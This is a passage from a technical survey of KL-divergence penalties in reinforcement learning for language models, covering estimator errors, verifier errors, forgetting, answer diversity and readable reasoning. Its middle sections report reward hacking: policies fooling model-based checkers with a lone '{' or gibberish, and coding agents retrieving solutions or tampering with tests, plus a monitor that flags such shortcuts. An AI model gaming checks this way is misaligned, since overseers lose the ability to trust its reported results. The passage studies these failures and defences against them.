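As the theory predicts, using $k_1$ in the loss barely differs from using no penalty. $k_2$, which gives the correct gradient, did slightly worse than $k_3$, probably because it restrains the policy more. Both were far behind the unpenalized run. When the policy makes a token much more likely than the reference does, the $k_3$ weight levels off at 1, while the correct weight, which $k_2$ gives, keeps growing. For a token raised from 0.001 to 0.9, the $k_3$ weight is about 1 and the $k_2$ weight is about 6.8. A corrected penalty can therefore hold back newly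 learned behaviour more strongly at the same β.

This experiment provides limited evidence about reasoning recipes because its KL coefficient is so large. Its β of 0.5 is 500 times DeepSeek-R1's 0.001, and a penalty that strong would probably hinder learning with any working estimator. Shah and colleagues' smallest on-policy coefficient was also large, at 50 times DeepSeek-R1's.

Zhang and colleagues tested a larger redesign called regularized policy gradients. They derived losses with the correct ratios for both directions of the divergence, clipped large ratios, and periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one. They trained Qwen3-4B on *DAPO*'s mathematics questions for 400 steps, with a context of 8,000 tokens. On AIME 2024, three of their four variants finished between 57% and 59%, compared with 54% for *DAPO* and 38% for GRPO. The fourth, which penalized the usual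 direction, reached 45%.

These scores show that a method with a KL penalty can compete with *DAPO*, which has none. Zhang and colleagues also used several of *DAPO*'s techniques and updated the reference policy during training, so we can't tell from the scores how much the corrected estimator contributed. The three successful variants included both directions of the divergence, so penalizing the opposite direction was evidently not harmful in itself.

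### Could a faulty estimate explain the case against the penalty?

The ablation by Hu and colleagues is the hardest to explain this way, because one of their penalized runs had the penalty in the reward and still did worse than the run with no penalty. If it used the conventional $k_1$, its gradient was correct. Its worse result could have come from a high β or from the incentive to write shorter responses, but not from the fault in the $k_3$ loss.

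The Skywork result is a better candidate for an estimator problem, because the pull toward the reference policy was surprisingly strong for β = 0.001. If He and colleagues used GRPO's $k_3$ loss, it would have pulled hardest on tokens that the first training stage had made much rarer than in the original model. Making two updates per batch could have strengthened the pull further. Repeating the run with the corrected estimator would show whether the penalty itself or its implementation stopped the improvement.

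The estimator seems less likely to be the cause in the NVIDIA projects. Liu and colleagues report that ProRL, a project related to *Scaling Up RL*, used $k_2$ in the loss. If *Scaling Up RL* also used $k_2$, the penalty came to dominate its loss even with an estimator that is correct on-policy. The outdated reference policy would then be the more likely explanation, although with four updates per batch, the $k_2$ loss would also have been somewhat biased.

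The fault in $k_3$ may have helped in the video experiments by Liao and colleagues, where GRPO with β = 0.0001 prevented a collapse. If a token became 10,000 times less likely than under the reference policy, the $k_3$ loss would push its probability back up with a weight of about 1 after multiplication by β, comparable to an ordinary advantage. The intended penalty would give a weight of only 0.001.

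Estimator errors probably made some penalized runs worse, especially those with large drift or stale responses. The errors matter less early in training, when the policy is still near the reference, because δ is close to 1 and the $k_2$ and $k_3$ losses give almost the same gradient. But a better estimator has not reversed the main finding in mathematics. Unpenalized training did much better than training with the correct $k_2$ gradient, although the penalized run used a very high β. DeepSeek also found, after correcting its estimator, that a weak penalty or none could work better in mathematics.

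Practical advice now differs on where to put the penalty. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends putting it in the reward until training libraries adopt the ratio correction. Zhang and Ba prefer to keep it in the loss with a corrected estimator, because they found that a penalty on whole responses did not help long reasoning. Shah and colleagues' results cannot settle this disagreement because the responses in their experiments were short.

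The case for keeping some penalty is stronger when training uses old responses. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with arithmetic, using responses from versions of the model up to 5, 10 or 20 training steps old. At β = 0.005, both $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss kept training stable where runs without a penalty became unstable. They found the same with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, so even the flawed GRPO version, $k_3$ in the loss, was better than no penalty when the responses were old enough.

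## Imperfect verifiers and reward hacking without the penalty

A verifier can withhold reward from a correct response (a false negative) or give reward to a wrong one (a false positive). The policy can exploit false positives. How common each error is depends on the kind of verifier, so the claim that a verifier removes the need to limit drift holds better for some tasks than for others.

### Answer checkers

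Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs that check mathematical answers by fixed rules. They collected 8,000 responses to questions from four training sets and had GPT-4o compare each with the reference answer. On responses from a strong reasoning model, at least 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct. But the programs rejected many correct answers, such as 45° where the reference answer was π/4. On the hardest training set, the simplest program accepted only 78% of correct answers. On general science questions, the three programs accepted between 35% and 58% of correct answers.

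These rejections affected stronger models more, because they solved questions whose answers can take many forms. An answer checker can therefore become less accurate as the policy improves, as a reward model does, but the policy cannot exploit most of the checker's errors. The original argument for dropping the penalty is therefore still fairly sound for exact answer matching.

An audit of the checker's accuracy covers only the final answer. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes two ways models gamed a reward for medical multiple-choice questions. Some revealed the answer before reasoning, and others put their reasoning outside the required tags. The audit would miss both, because the answers could still be correct.

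### Model-based verifiers

One remedy for false negatives is to have a language model recheck answers that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues did this while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model doing the rechecking, the policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with rules alone.

Fine-tuning the second checker on examples of grading raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on answers that the rules had rejected. Yet training with this more accurate checker went worse. The reward surged after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy later fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the checker accepted. Reward hacking also appeared on a second mathematics set after about 400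 steps and on general science questions after about 200.

The off-the-shelf checker had a similar flaw. When Huang and colleagues gave it meaningless symbols as answers, it accepted 23.6% of them, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version. They suggest that their policy never exploited this flaw because the policy was too weak. A checker that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning accepted only 0.2%. In a training run with that checker, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment and no hacking appeared.

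These failures closely resemble the "easily easily easily!" that Ziegler and colleagues' unpenalized model produced when trained against a sentiment classifier. A verifier that is itself a language model has the weaknesses of a learned reward, even when it is given the correct answer. But Huang and colleagues used β = 0 throughout, so we can't tell from their runs whether a KL penalty would have prevented the collapse.

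### Unit tests for coding agents

Tests check what a program does, but not how an agent wrote it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, examines agents that receive a software repository with a reported problem and earn a reward if the repaired code passes tests. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories' histories and blocked network access for tasks that did not need it.

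Agents still found shortcuts. In 4.3% of attempts on the training tasks, they retrieved material containing the solution, and 72% of these attempts passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed less often, at 47%. As reinforcement learning continued, the pass rate could keep rising even as the share of tasks that agents solved without shortcuts fell sharply.

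The team responded with a monitor that inspects an agent's commands, network use and edits, and reduces the reward when they match a list of suspicious patterns. After each training interval, a reviewing agent looked for new tricks to add to the list. The averages over three benchmarks, in percent of tasks, were:

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed using a flagged shortcut | 28.57 | 0.56 |
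| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passed in total | 68.79 | 61.09 |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points while honest solutions rose by 20, so judging by that rate alone would have favoured the worse model. However, the monitor both shaped the reward and determined which passes counted as honest, so any shortcut it missed would have counted as a success.

### When verifier errors slow learning and when they reverse it

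Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse verifiers that make random errors. Their theory depends mainly on one number,

$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR},$$

where TPR is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts and FPR is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong response, the probability $p$ of the wrong one changes under GRPO at the rate

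$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2,$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong responses eventually disappear and errors only slow the process. At $J=0.5$, for example, training takes roughly twice as many steps. If $J$ is negative, training makes the model worse.

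To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verifier's verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps with β = 0. The model solved 12.8% of validation problems before training.

| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
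| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The reversal below zero is large. The claim that errors affect only speed has less support. The noisy runs ended well below the clean one, and Rad and colleagues did not train long enough to see whether those runs would catch up.

A KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference policy's error rate, so $p$ settles between 0 and 1. The policy therefore keeps producing both correct and wrong responses, whether $J$ is positive or negative. If the verifier's errors are random, the average rewards of correct and wrong responses differ by $J$, and the optimal penalized policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct response by $e^{J/\beta}$. If the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time, a verifier with $J=-0.1$ reduces success to 0.9% at β = 0.04 and to practically zero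 at β = 0.001. At β = 1 success falls only to 9.1%, but even a perfect verifier can raise it only to 23%. Rad and colleagues write that KL regularization is useful for stability but cannot make a misleading verifier informative.

Random errors are also a poor model of reward hacking, which depends on whether some wrong response passes reliably and whether the policy can find it. A verifier that accepts 86% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones can still be hacked despite its $J=0.85$. If that 1% includes a "{" that passes every time, the "{" gets a higher average reward than a correct answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared training on deliberately degraded verifiers with training on an exact reward. One verifier that erred toward acceptance lowered the true reward in every replication, and another did more damage.

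### The price of a hack

Suppose a model cannot solve a coding problem honestly but has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a program that fools the tests. As with a correct answer that rare, always writing it means a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. The hack earns a reward of 1, and the penalty depends on β:

| β | Penalty for always hacking | Hack's probability under the optimal penalized policy |
|---|---|---|
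| 0.001 | 0.014 | Almost exactly 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.99999 |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.022 |
| 0.2 | 2.76 | 0.00015 |

At *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, a hack still has a net reward of 0.45 after the penalty. At DeepSeek-R1's 0.001, the penalty removes little more than 1% of the reward and barely deters hacking. The penalty starts to deter hacking at about β = 0.07, where it equals the reward. GRPO's rescaling weakens this deterrent further, because when one response in a group of 16 passes, its advantage exceeds the others' by 4.1, compared with 1 without rescaling.

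Raising β is an unattractive solution, because it would deter equally rare correct answers just as much.

The penalty works better when the model can also solve the problem honestly. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), Li, Pandey and Chen use the formula for the optimal policy to show that, at any positive β, hacks make up the same share of accepted answers as they did under the reference policy. If an honest solution has a reference probability of 10% and the hack one in a million, the optimal policy hacks about once in 100,000 accepted answers. At β = 0, any mix of hacks and honest solutions is optimal, which is a good theoretical reason to keep even a tiny penalty.

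But this protection requires the verifier to reward honest answers and hacks equally. False negatives that are harmless in themselves can remove it by giving the hack a higher expected reward. If the verifier randomly rejects 14% of correct answers but always accepts the hack, the optimal policy multiplies the hack's odds relative to the honest solution by $e^{0.14/\beta}$. At β = 0.04 the factor is 33 and the hack stays rare. Below about β = 0.012 the hack becomes more likely than the honest solution, and at β = 0.001 the policy almost always uses the hack.

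A policy also has to sample a hack before training can reinforce it. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses per step. At that rate, an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance on every question would appear about once every 122 steps, or three or four times by step 450. An exploit that worked on only one question would take far longer to appear.

Li and colleagues found another reason why exploits that work on many problems are worse. They trained a small transformer on 64 multiplication problems with only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. The verifier accepted the correct answer and a planted wrong one. Before training, the wrong answer made up about 13% of accepted responses. When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, its share fell to 2.5%, because the verifier rejected it on the other problems and the model used the same weights for all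 of them. When one wrong answer passed on every problem, its share averaged 16% across ten runs, with a range of 2% to 56%. Giving each problem its own parameters removed this pattern. An answer such as "{", which a checker may accept for any question, is more dangerous than one that passes on a single problem.

### When a verifier recognizes only some correct actions

In *GUI-Libra* (2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues argue for keeping the penalty on a different kind of task. They train models to operate phones and websites from screenshots, using recordings of completed tasks. At each step, the model earns most of its reward by choosing the recorded action. That action is valid, but others may be just as good, and the verifier treats them as failures. *GUI-Libra* calls such a reward partially verifiable.

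They prove a lower bound on the chance that a policy completes a task of at most $H$ steps:

$$\Pr(\text{success})\ \ge\ 1-H\,C\,(1-M-\bar\eta).$$

Here $M$ is the probability of choosing the recorded action, $\bar\eta$ is the probability of choosing a valid alternative, and $C$ is the worst case of how much more often the policy visits a screen than that screen appears in the recordings. Tests on recordings measure only $M$, so they can mislead if training moves the policy to unfamiliar screens or changes how often it chooses valid alternatives.

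If the policy stays within ε nats of the reference policy on every screen, $C$ can grow by at most $H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}/\rho$, where ρ is the frequency of the rarest recorded screen, and $\bar\eta$ can exceed the reference policy's average chance of departing from the recording by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. With ε = 0.02, the second limit is a useful 10 percentage points. But for a 20-step task whose rarest screen has a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the first limit is 40,000, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything about success. The theory gives a plausible reason for the penalty to help, but experiments have to show whether it does.

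Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with four values of β. AndroidWorld measures whether it completes tasks on a live phone system, while AndroidControl compares single actions with recordings:

| β | AndroidWorld (%) | AndroidControl, one attempt (%) | AndroidControl, best of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7 | 49.8 | 58.0 |
| 0.001 | 25.2 | 55.8 | 65.8 |
| 0.01 | 21.7 | 51.5 | 64.8 |
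| 0.05 | 20.0 | 49.8 | 66.1 |

The best setting scored 3.5 points higher on AndroidWorld than the unpenalized one, or about four of the benchmark's 116 tasks. That difference is small, but it was the same when training started from a model with simpler supervised training (20.9% against 17.4%). On a web benchmark, however, β = 0 gave the highest single-attempt score.

Training rewards were similar with and without the penalty, but without it, test performance fell as the reward rose. Yang and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking. Overfitting may be a better description, because the policy was not being rewarded for wrong actions. It was probably learning the habits of whoever made the recordings and losing valid alternatives, which would also explain why entropy fell. Pulling the policy toward a reference policy that still gives those alternatives some probability is a sensible remedy.

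The penalty also made offline tests more informative. Across saved checkpoints, the correlation between AndroidControl and AndroidWorld scores was 0.89 with a penalty and 0.63 without one. The stronger correlation may matter more than four extra tasks to developers who cannot test every checkpoint on live systems.

### Direct evidence on the penalty and hacking

Few experiments vary β and measure hacking directly. The *GUI-Libra* runs come close, but their reward fails mainly by missing valid actions. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on grade-school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as judge. Although the judge could see the correct answers, the policy learned to hack it and the true reward collapsed. To prevent this,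 they penalized the size of the reward's gradient:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]-\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]\big\|^2.$$

The coefficient γ sets the strength of this penalty, which is based on the idea that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a slight change to a response would lose the reward. The gradient grew just as the hacking began. With the penalty, the policy no longer hacked the judge, and its true reward improved. It also performed better than a KL penalty across the experiments, without tying the policy to its starting point. The proof assumes continuous actions, which language models do not have, and does not rule out hacks on broad, flat regions of the reward.

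A KL penalty too weak to deter a hack might still delay it. The size of the penalty on a hack indicates where training would end after unlimited optimization, but a run of ordinary length may stop well before that. One way to test this would be to repeat the run with the "{" exploit at β = 0, 0.001 and 0.04, using several seeds for each. The results would show whether the penalty prevents the exploit, delays it beyond step 450 or makes no difference. The answer matters for more than benchmark scores. Li and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and others in which reward hacking in production training generalized into broader misalignment.

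### Repairing the verifier

The best argument for repairing the verifier is that a repair can distinguish hacks from correct answers, which the KL penalty cannot. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) makes this precise by comparing two worlds with the same verifier. In one, every accepted response is correct, while in the other some are hacks. Training produces exactly the same records in both, so no method that relies only on those records can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. This limit applies to the KL penalty because it uses only the policies and the verifier's rewards.

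Moya and colleagues tested an alternative to the KL penalty on Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. It had first learned from a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. GRPO raised acceptance on test prompts to 99.4%, but only 2.2% of responses were correct. If the model matched the mixture on every prompt, an ideal KL-penalized policy would have kept hacks at half of the accepted responses. Moya and colleagues instead audited accepted responses and used the results to steer each update away from hacks. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The audits revealed the true answer, which is easy to do for digit replacement but takes a lot of work for a large software change.

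Repairing a verifier can also help little if the repair targets the wrong errors. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. Li and colleagues recommend starting with wrong answers that the model already gives on many prompts.

Better verifiers also require extra computation. The model that rechecked rejected answers added 25.7% to Huang and colleagues' training time, several times the 6% to 8% estimated earlier for a reference model. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) also objects to the extra computation needed for a reward model or a language-model judge.

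The best argument for the KL penalty is that it does not require anyone to know the hack in advance. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves, and the Qwen team had to keep extending its list of shortcuts. A repaired verifier does not discourage a new shortcut until a reviewer finds it, whereas a KL penalty discourages every large departure from the reference policy. However, the penalty is weak at the small values of β common in reasoning recipes. The measured benefits of repair are much larger than any yet shown for the penalty, so repair is the better first step wherever developers can check what their verifier accepts. The case for the penalty is stronger where they cannot, as with a language-model judge or a recording that shows only one of several valid actions.

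## Effects on forgetting, diversity and readable reasoning

A KL penalty also discourages changes that the reward does not measure. A model trained on mathematics could get worse at following instructions, start using only one method for each problem, or write reasoning that is hard to follow, and its mathematics score might not reflect any of these changes. Reinforcement learning can have these effects with or without a penalty, so comparing a trained model with its starting point does not isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

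### Forgetting

Training a network on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which was run with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. Across dozens of runs with different settings, GRPO improved the new skill while scores on unrelated tests barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old skills, most sharply in mathematics.

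Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, with the starting model first, measured on prompts from the new task. In a small image classifier, a quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The usual direction, with the trained model first, explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the first divergence explained only 71%.

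A further experiment on the chemistry task suggests why GRPO drifted so little. Two methods that trained on the model's own samples, including one that ignored wrong answers, kept the model close to its starting point. Two that trained on fixed data moved it further for the same accuracy. Training on a model's own samples can reinforce only responses the model already gives, which limits drift even at β = 0.

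Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested how the KL penalty affects forgetting. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, on general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, or on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They measured the average drop in score on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety tests. GRPO without the penalty (β = 0) gave about the same combination of learning and forgetting as GRPO with it (β = 0.05), except in the Llama models trained on instruction following. The choice between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning mattered far more. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on Countdown, it lost 36.4 points on the other tasks after supervised fine-tuning but none after GRPO, which also improved its Countdown score more.

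Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between drift and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues had. The correlation was 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a straight line. Their results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct show why, with KL again measured from the starting model and the loss given in percentage points:

| Training method | Instruction following | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
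| Supervised, on the starting model's own correct answers | KL 25.0, loss 3.0 | KL 3.0, loss 14.0 | KL 896.1, loss 19.5 |
| Supervised, on a larger model's answers | KL 47.8, loss 6.2 | KL 9.2, loss 11.9 | KL 846.6, loss 29.5 |
| GRPO, β = 0.05 | KL 1.5, loss 0.6 | KL 0.4, loss 0.5 | KL 34.9, loss 0.9 |

On every task, GRPO had the smallest KL and caused the least forgetting. But GRPO on Countdown had a far larger KL than either supervised method on MMLU, and still caused far less forgetting. Comparing tasks may be unfair, because longer responses accumulate more KL. Even on MMLU alone, though, the supervised method with the larger KL caused slightly less forgetting. A low KL is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its other skills.

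Neither study tested the conditions in which drift is most likely to do harm. Chen and colleagues trained for two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 examples and updated the model immediately after each batch of samples. NVIDIA's runs were far longer and made several updates per batch. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning on old responses, and they write that the behaviour of much larger models remains unknown. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning caused forgetting when the new task was far enough from anything the starting policy did.

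The penalty had a larger effect when training moved from one kind of task to another. In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers at Meituan and Nanyang Technological University trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on chat. They rescaled the final mathematics scores so that 100 means the model kept everything it had before the chat stage, and 0 means it forgot as much as a model trained on chat without a penalty:

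| Penalty during chat training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usual direction, trained policy first | 68 | 26 | −340 |
| Opposite direction, reference policy first | 71 | 73 | 45 |
| Opposite direction, correct responses only | 72 | 75 | 46 |

The usual penalty prevented much of the forgetting in the smallest model but made it worse in the largest. The effect may be smaller than −340 makes it look, because the score is relative to how much the unpenalized model forgot. If that model lost one point, a score of −340 means the penalized model lost 4.4 points. The penalized 4-billion-parameter model also learned less about chat than the unpenalized one, so the run may simply have gone badly. The chat reward came from a learned reward model, which is a reason to use a penalty regardless of its effect on forgetting.

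The penalties with the reference policy first worked at all three sizes. They discourage the policy from dropping any response that the reference policy gives. The version limited to correct responses replays only stored answers that passed the verifier, so the policy can still abandon wrong ones. Some of the benefit may come from this rehearsal, which a developer could also provide by mixing old tasks into the training data.

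### Pass@k and the variety of correct answers

A policy can stay close to its starting point and still lose most of its variety. In the earlier example, where correct answer A starts out nine times as likely as correct answer B, the fully correct policy closest to the starting point keeps both answers and has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats. A policy that always gives A has a divergence of 2.41 nats. Keeping drift small therefore does little to preserve B, even though it protects other skills.

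The usual test for lost variety is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) gives the standard estimate from $n$ samples, of which $c$ are correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With 4 correct answers among 64 samples, pass@1 is 6% and pass@16 is 69%. Suppose one model always solves the first of two questions and never the second, while another solves each question in 30% of samples. The first model has the higher pass@1, at 50% against 30%. With 16 samples it still scores 50%, while the second model reaches 99.7%.

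Reinforcement learning often makes a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it in many. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) summarizes experiments by Yue and others in which RLVR models did better at small $k$ but their base models overtook them as $k$ grew. In a small test on Qwen3-14B, *What Broke & Why* reports that training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those scores match 20 and 19 questions solved out of 30, so the decline may be a single question.

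The crossover does not always appear. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics, and the trained model stayed ahead of the starting model on all four benchmarks up to $k=32$. None of these results isolates the effect of the penalty, since that requires comparing runs that differ in β.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, provide such runs. They built a benchmark of tasks with many valid solutions, such as colouring a graph or choosing ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional targets. Their verifier checks whether a solution is correct and also identifies which solution it is. If a share $q_c$ of a model's correct responses to a question gives solution $c$, they measure diversity as

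$$1-\sum_c q_c^2,$$

the chance that two correct responses give different solutions. A 90/10 split between A and B scores 0.18. The 73-to-1 ratio that plain gradient ascent reached in the earlier example scores about 0.03.

They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with Dr. GRPO and six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. On the snack task, diversity fell from 0.91 in the starting model to zero after training without a penalty. At β = 0.3, diversity was 0.93, and the model found a valid snack within eight attempts 82.5% of the time. Removing the penalty clearly caused a loss of diversity on this task that a strong penalty would have prevented.

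On algebra problems, the same β left diversity at only 0.10 and pass@8 at 20.7%. The formula for the optimal penalized policy may explain why the penalty limits performance much more on some tasks than on others. At β = 0.3, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of a correct answer by 28. A model that starts with a 50% success rate can reach 97%, but one that starts at 1% can reach only 22%. A strong penalty is therefore practical mainly on tasks that the model can already do.

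d'Aliberti and colleagues also tried an alternative that does not use the reference policy. It stores one verified example of each distinct solution the model finds and trains on the stored examples with equal weight. On the algebra problems, this raised pass@8 to 81.6%, although diversity was just 0.04. On graph colouring, it achieved a better balance of accuracy and diversity than any of the six penalties. On the snack task, the strong penalty was better on both measures. Replay can preserve solutions the reference policy rarely gives, but only after the model has found them, and it needs a verifier that can tell solutions apart.

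The choice of objective also matters without a KL penalty. On AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems, Dr. GRPO reduced pass@32 from 87.5% to 76.7%. MaxRL, a related method that gives more weight to correct answers when they are rare, reduced it only to 85.0%. That result is from one training run, but it suggests that part of the drop comes from how the algorithm weights correct answers.

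In other experiments, training reduced variety even with a KL penalty. Nicolicioiu and colleagues used the penalty in all their runs when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs in which each route passed through a different category of objects, such as birds or fruits. GRPO still produced relatively few kinds of route. Adding a reward for responses whose route differed from the others in their group increased the variety significantly.

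Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, found that pass@k fell both with the usual penalty and with none. Either way, the trained models could answer only about 85% of the problems they had previously solved. On tasks unlike the training data, the usual penalty did worse than no penalty. The researchers attribute the penalty's poor results to its direction, because a divergence with the trained policy first lets that policy drop some of the reference policy's answers. That explanation is incomplete, since the ideal policy under this penalty keeps the reference policy's ratios among equally correct answers.

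Their alternative first samples from the starting model to find questions it answers almost perfectly. Training then uses those stored samples to apply a KL penalty on these questions, with the reference policy as the first argument of the divergence, and applies no penalty on harder questions. This improved pass@1 and pass@k over GRPO on mathematics and database queries. It also needs no reference model during training, which removes one of the original objections to a penalty.

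### Readable reasoning

Jiao and colleagues measured one form of readability by having a frozen copy of the starting model predict the trained model's reasoning, token by token. Their score is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the frozen copy gave to the actual next token. Lower values mean the text is more predictable to this weaker model.

Tandem training is a proposed way to keep reasoning predictable without a KL penalty. The model being trained and a frozen copy write each response together, with a coin flip at each word boundary deciding which one writes the next word. The verifier scores the finished response, and GRPO updates only the trained model, using only the tokens it wrote. Reasoning that the weaker, frozen copy cannot continue tends to end in a wrong answer and so earns less reward.

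The table compares this method with GRPO on competition mathematics. The last column shows how much of its pass@4 each model kept when it alternated reasoning steps with the frozen copy:

| Training | Pass@4 alone (%) | Cross-entropy (nats per token) | Pass@4 kept when alternating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best checkpoint (step 200) | 55.56 | 0.129 | 94.3 |
| GRPO, step 120 | 53.14 | 0.114 | 95.2 |
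| GRPO with β = 0.001 | 55.24 | 0.131 | 94.3 |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 50.15 | 0.114 | 98.0 |
| Tandem (step 120) | 54.85 | 0.118 | 99.8 |

A KL penalty of 0.1 made the reasoning more predictable, but a penalty of 0.001 did not. With the 0.1 penalty, pass@4 was 5.4 points lower than with plain GRPO. Stopping plain GRPO at step 120 gave the same cross-entropy as the 0.1 penalty, with a drop of 2.4 points. The 0.1 penalty helped the model keep more of its score when alternating, but its total score in that setting was the lowest of the five. The accuracy figures have standard errors of about 2 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

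The weak penalty failed because it was far smaller than GRPO's advantages. Subtracting the trained model's own cross-entropy from the frozen copy's gives a rough estimate of the KL divergence per token, which was 0.066 nats for plain GRPO. At β = 0.001, the penalty on that divergence is about 0.00007, while the advantages are typically around 1. Restoring a penalty of this size would do almost nothing for readability by this measure.

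How well a weaker model predicts a text is also an imperfect measure of how easily people can read it. The tokens that plain GRPO overused most were headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, which a person could read without trouble. Tandem training instead favoured phrases that connect one step to the next. Conversely, a weaker model might easily predict a passage in two languages if it also tended to mix them.

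Language mixing is the best-known readability problem in these models. Jiao and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning became less readable and switched languages unprompted. DeepSeek trained the model with a KL penalty (β = 0.001), so removing the penalty cannot have been the cause. We would need a matching run at β = 0 to tell whether the penalty made the mixing less common.

For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, based on the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the intended language. DeepSeek reported that this made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. The reward targets only language mixing, whereas a KL penalty also limits other changes to the reasoning. Jiao and colleagues also cite the algebraic shorthand that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra invented to plan its moves in the ARC-AGI-3 games, which a language-consistency reward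 would do little to prevent.

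## Limits on drift from the sampling policy

Recipes without a KL penalty still limit how far each batch of training moves the model. These limits apply to drift from the sampling policy, which generated the latest responses, rather than from the reference policy. They range from PPO's clipping to newer rules that discard single tokens or whole responses.

### A wider clipping range for rare tokens

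With the usual clipping limit of 0.2, the objective rewards raising a token's probability from 0.01 only as far as 0.012 in one batch. A token that starts at 0.9 has no effective upper limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. *DAPO* argues that this asymmetry favours tokens that are already likely and holds back exploration. In its runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

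*DAPO* therefore raised the upper limit to 0.28, a change it calls Clip-Higher. The rare token can now reach 0.0128 in one batch. The difference is tiny, but it compounds. Climbing from 0.01 to 0.5 takes at least 22 batches at the old limit and 16 at the new one. Entropy stayed higher with the wider range. The researchers left the lower limit at 0.2 because they expected a looser one to push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

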